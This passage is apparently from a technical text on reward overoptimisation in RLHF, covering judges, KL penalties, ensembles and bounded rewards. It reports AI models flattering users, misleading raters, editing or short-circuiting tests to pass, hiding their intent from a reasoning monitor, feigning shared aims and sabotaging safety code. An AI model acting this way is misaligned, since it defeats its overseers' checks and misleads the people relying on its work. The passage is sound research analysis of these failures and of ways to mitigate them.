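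This bias appeared in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update also included several other changes, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

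A confident tone can hide mistakes from annotators. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive a model's answers were and found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a related effect of RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People working under time limits were more likely to accept a model's wrong answers after it had been trained with RLHF. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about a text and 18% for programming, while the models became no better at the tasks.

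### A frozen judge and a co-trained judge

Bou and colleagues compared a fixed judge with one that kept learning. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a plausible research abstract, without giving it a title or topic. The examples to imitate were 5,000 real biomedical abstracts.

In one run, the reward came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model used without further training. Haiku compared each generated abstract with a real one and chose the one that seemed real. The policy earned 1 if Haiku chose the generated abstract and 0 otherwise. Haiku was told that the real abstracts were medical or biomedical.

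The reward rose steadily, but the abstracts became less varied and did not become biomedical. At the end, 125 of 128 were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. The two abstracts that Bou and colleagues print both received the full reward. They contain different measurements, but both describe a 28-day exposure and begin almost identically.

In the other run, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge trained alongside the policy, using the RAL method described earlier. Nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their diversity fell at first, then returned to about its original level.

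The likely reason is that a frozen judge's mistakes are never corrected, so the policy can exploit them throughout training. Haiku was given one pair at a time, so it could not detect that almost every generated abstract was about oysters. A co-trained judge would be trained on hundreds of oyster abstracts labelled as generated and would learn to score them lower. The reward in the second run rose and fell repeatedly, as we would expect if the policy kept finding weaknesses and the judge kept correcting them.

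However, the two judges also differed in ways other than whether they kept learning. They were different models, Haiku compared pairs of abstracts while Qwen scored them one at a time, and only Qwen trained on the biomedical examples. A fairer test would compare the Qwen judge with a copy frozen partway through training. In a similar test, Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting their discriminator, and the policy's answers grew to nearly three times the length of the demonstrations. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that updating the reward helps.

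Some loss of variety may be unrelated to errors in the reward. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) found that language models often represent different texts in similar ways. An update that makes a token more likely in one context can therefore make it more likely in many others, which concentrates the policy on fewer outputs. This could have contributed to the narrowing in both runs, but it doesn't explain why the frozen judge rewarded abstracts on the wrong subject.

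### KL penalties and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. At the same KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but their gold scores were not measurably higher. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

To choose the penalty's strength or when to stop training, developers need to know when quality peaks, and they can't tell this from the proxy score. They can instead ask people to compare the policy's latest responses with earlier ones. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 50% to 45% in most cases but not a fall of 1 or 2 points. Early stopping also gives up any improvement that further training could have made on prompts where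 the reward was still reliable.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough. A policy can then gain an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original model.

Suppose the probability that the learned reward overrates a response by more than $t$ points is $1/t^2$. The reference policy then produces a response overrated by more than a million points once in a trillion times. A policy that produces such responses once in a thousand times gains more than 1,000 points on average. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.02, because 99.9% of its responses come from the same distribution as before. With any ordinary coefficient, the KL penalty is tiny compared with that gain.

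If the errors are light-tailed, this strategy requires a much larger KL divergence. For example, if errors above $t$ have probability $e^{-t}$, gaining the same 1,000 points would require a KL divergence of about 1,000. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, so their result mainly matters for other rewards that developers might use. A reward with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe. For example, if a reward model favours longer answers where extra length makes them worse, training on it will lower quality.

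Bou and colleagues' settings for the abstract experiment included a KL penalty too. It did not prevent the collapse onto oysters.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several reward models, so a response has to score well with all or most of them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two cautious methods that Coste and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining the scores. One uses the lowest score, and the other lowers the average when the models disagree. The table applies both methods to three responses with invented scores, using the average minus the variance for the second.

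| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −7.6 |
| Bad, overrated by every model | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

A plain average ranks both bad responses above the good one. Either cautious rule corrects the error made by a single model, but no rule corrects an error that all the models share.

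Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding models. If each model's errors have variance 1 and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $m$ models has error variance $\rho + (1-\rho)/m$. With $\rho = 0.5$, five models reduce the variance to 0.6, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. Using the earlier formula and a quality variance of 1, the share of measured improvement that is real rises from 50% with one model to 63% with five, and never exceeds 67%. With $\rho = 0.1$, five models raise that share to 78%.

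Making the models as different as possible therefore helps. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds outperformed a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because the members still made similar errors. Separate pretraining also takes far more compute. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, notes that cautious rules can greatly reduce overoptimisation, especially when labels are noisy. They help less against a preference for flattery that runs through the whole dataset, since every model would learn it.

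### Refreshed and bounded rewards

Gao and colleagues estimated in theory how much developers gain by retraining the reward model on fresh labels, the remedy described in the previous section. They divided the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, and assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same. The final gold score is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

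With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 4$, the predicted quality rises from 1.23 with one reward model to 2.61 with two. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and it can't hold for many stages because it would predict unlimited quality. It also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so refreshing the reward wouldn't recover the improvement lost to independent noise.

Fresh labels also leave out any mistake that people don't notice. A co-trained judge needs no new labels, but a policy can satisfy it by inventing results, as happened with the grant abstracts.

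Another option is to keep the reward within fixed limits. If no response can score above 1, a response that appears once in a thousand responses adds at most 0.001 to the average reward, which rules out the extreme gains in Kwa and colleagues' argument. But limiting the reward doesn't make it accurate. Haiku's reward was always 0 or 1, and the policy still collapsed.

GRPO also rescales the rewards for each prompt, which can undo part of the benefit. If one of eight attempts scores 0.51 and the rest score 0.50, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. A tiny but consistent error in the learned reward can therefore influence the policy as strongly as a large one.

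### When the exploited reward is a test

Replacing the reward model with a verifier does not end reward hacking, because policies can also exploit hand-written rules and tests. In Countdown-Code, for example, the policy can edit the file that tests its solution. Bou and colleagues saw little of this, while Damani and colleagues, who had first trained their model on examples of cheating, saw much more. RAL's judge also had an advantage because its input stated whether the policy had changed the test file, and none of the example solutions had changed it.

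OpenAI found similar behaviour while training a frontier reasoning model on programming tasks, using tests as the reward. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that the model learned to make tests pass without solving the task, for instance by ending the program before the tests could fail. A second language model could often detect this by reading the first model's reasoning. The researchers then added this monitor's verdict to the reward, making it a learned reward. After heavy training on it, the first model hid its intentions and kept cheating, so the monitor became less reliable.

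In Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real Anthropic programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

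The exploited reward was again a set of tests, so the study isn't direct evidence about learned reward models. Exploiting a learned reward might have similar effects, but cheating on a test is a more obvious violation than writing a longer or more flattering answer, so a model might generalise differently from the two. The researchers also chose vulnerable tasks and told the model about the cheats, so the 12% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary training would produce sabotage.

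Ordinary RLHF with chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted more independently. Three other measures worked better: preventing the cheating itself, using more varied prompts in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The last measure, called inoculation prompting, largely stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other situations, even though the model still learned to cheat. Developers who want working programs therefore still have to fix the flawed tests that reward cheating.
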